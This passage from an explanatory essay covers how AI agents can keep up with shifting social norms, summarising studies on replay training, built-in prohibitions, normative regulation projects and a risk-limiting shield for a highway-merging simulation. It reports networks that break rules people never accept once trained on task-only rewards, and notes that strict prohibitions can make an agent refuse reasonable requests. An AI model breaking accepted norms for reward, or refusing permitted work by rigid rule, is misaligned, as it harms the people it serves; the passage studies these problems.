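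Small neural networks behaved similarly. Brennan and colleagues gave networks 20,000 lessons that reflected human judgements, then 3,000 that rewarded only the task. In situations where people never accept the task, a network that kept replaying its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time by the end of training. Networks that learned only from the latest lesson broke it more than 97% of the time after about 500 task-only lessons. When the task-only lessons came first, the network with full replay still broke the rule about 10% of the time after 20,000 human lessons, while one without replay fell below 10% within about 30 lessons. These networks had only two or three inputs, so the results may not carry over to large models.

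One option is to make the agent's resistance to change depend on who is teaching it. The agent could revise its conduct after an agreed change of norms but ignore the incidental rewards of its other training. Brennan and colleagues suggest something close to this, which is to prevent task-only training from changing the policy. This approach requires a reliable way to recognise the legitimate teachers, and it gives them a great deal of power.

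### Prohibitions and other limits on learning

Some conduct may be too dangerous to leave to learning. In the same model, an agent with no initial leaning breaks a rule about 4.5 times in 139 encounters, even though people never reward it for this. An agent that starts with a leaning against breaking the rule, equivalent to 10,000 lessons, breaks it 0.014 times on average. Only a prohibition guarantees that the agent never breaks it. Brennan and colleagues therefore recommend building in a prohibition where the designer is sure that people will never accept the action.

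That condition is hard to meet if mores change, because the designer has to be sure about future people too. In the model, if people actually want the forbidden action 5% of the time, a group of 100 copies with no initial leaning has a 92% chance of surviving 139 encounters, while the groups with the strong leaning and the prohibition each have a 0.1% chance. The model exaggerates the harm from such a mistake, since copies that take the wrong action leave no successors. A real agent that refused a reasonable request would usually just be less useful.

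A milder form of selection allows a compromise in which an agent holds firmly to a rule but can still change it given enough evidence. If copies that refuse a task people wanted still produce half as many successors, an agent does best to refuse every time until the evidence suggests that people want the task more than half the time. After 100 lessons in good conduct, such an agent would keep the rule through the next 100 contrary lessons, whereas the original learner would probably have broken it after 12.

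ACCELER-AI, the French project that Matignon coordinates, treats changes in accepted morals as one of the things a system must adapt to. People would continually give the system their values and moral rules, and agents and people would learn from each other throughout the system's life. Meanwhile, a process of "normative regulation" would limit what the agents may learn. Regulators, users and other stakeholders would help to construct the system's ethics (Acceler-AI, 2023).

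The project has a grant of 430,397 euros. It is due to end on 31 January 2027, according to *ACCELER IA*, an entry by SyCoSMA, the research team that leads it. The project has published little about the bounding process. Its website, Acceler-AI, lists three publications, on multi-objective learning, capturing stakeholders' values, and settling dilemmas through users' preferences. A postdoctoral researcher joined in January 2026 to work on a norm-based approach to ethical learning, so results on the limits may still come.

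Limits can also be hard to update. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes normative restraining bolts, which penalise a learning agent for violating norms. Agents using the original version need retraining whenever someone updates a norm. A newer version aims to overcome such problems by treating each norm as a separate objective.

### Restricting actions while the agent catches up

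An agent that can't adapt in time can at least be more careful in the meantime. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a way to decide when this is necessary:

1. The agent summarises its recent experience as a point that represents current conditions, and forecasts where that point will be a short time later. The distance between the two points, A, is how much it will have to adapt.
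2. Tests during training show how large a change the agent can usually recover from in time. This is its capacity, C.
3. If A is larger than C, the agent lowers the highest risk it accepts from τ₀ to τ₀ − λ × (A/C − 1), where λ sets how strongly it reacts.
4. If the agent's chosen action exceeds the new limit, a shield replaces it with the safest permitted action or a cautious fallback.

Suppose the normal limit is 0.5, λ is 0.2, and the forecast change is 1.5 times what the agent can handle. The limit falls to 0.4, so the shield now blocks an action with a risk of 0.45. The agent can also use the same signal during learning by subtracting a penalty for risky actions from its reward.

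Tomashevskiy tested this in a simulation of cars merging onto a highway while the traffic's density, speed and aggressiveness changed. The table shows how often the agent was in an unsafe situation, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |
| Penalty only | 5.6% | 4.2% | 6.0% |
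| Shield only | 5.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Both | 4.4% | 5.4% | 4.0% |

Both methods made driving safer, but the test gives little evidence about recovery from a single change. Traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so the first 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others. The experiment also didn't include an always-strict shield for comparison, which would have shown whether the forecasts helped. It didn't measure how well the agent still did its job either, so some of the safety gain could come from timid driving.

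The method also suits seasonal change better than shifts in mores. A collision is bad in any traffic, so the shield's measure of risk stays valid when conditions change. After a shift in mores, that measure may be out of date. If it still rates heavy draws as harmless, the shield would keep allowing them. The designer would need to forecast the new norms and restrict the agent to actions that both the old and the new norms allow, such as drawing 1 kWh.

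### The cost of being late

In the earlier example, a household agent that reacted to each new season 20 days late lost 24 points a year. Suppose the same agent responds 20 days late when fairness gains weight on the shared grid. It draws 2 kWh instead of 1 and loses 0.08 points per evening, for a one-time loss of only 1.6 points.

That comparison treats everyone's losses as interchangeable, which makes moral lag look trivial. A household that adapts late to winter bears much of the discomfort itself, but one that adapts late to a norm of fairness leaves its neighbours short, and behaving well later doesn't make up for the evenings they went without. Also, nobody disputes that winter has come, whereas a supposed shift in mores may be temporary or a change for the worse.

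An agent therefore has to weigh two mistakes. Let c be the cost per evening of following a shift that is not real or not justified, and d the cost of ignoring one that is both. Following is better if the probability that the shift is real and justified exceeds

c / (c + d)

In the earlier table of shifts, moving from 2 kWh to 1 kWh too soon gives a loss of 0.10, and failing to move gives a loss of 0.08. The agent should move if it is at least 56% sure that the norm has shifted. If harm to neighbours counts three times as much as a loss to the household, the loss from failing to move rises to 0.24, and the agent needs to be only 29% sure.

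If fairness seems to have stopped mattering, 3 kWh may have become the best draw. Moving too soon means a loss of 0.10, or 0.30 with the extra weight on neighbours, while failing to move loses the household 0.15. The agent should therefore wait until it is 67% sure that the norm has changed. With these weights, it should require much weaker evidence to tighten its conduct than to relax it. A designer who edits judging agents by hand can apply the same standards of evidence to each edit.

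This asymmetry depends on whom delay harms, so it can reverse. If a neighbourhood drops a rule against sharing power with outsiders, an agent that is slow to stop following it leaves those outsiders without power.
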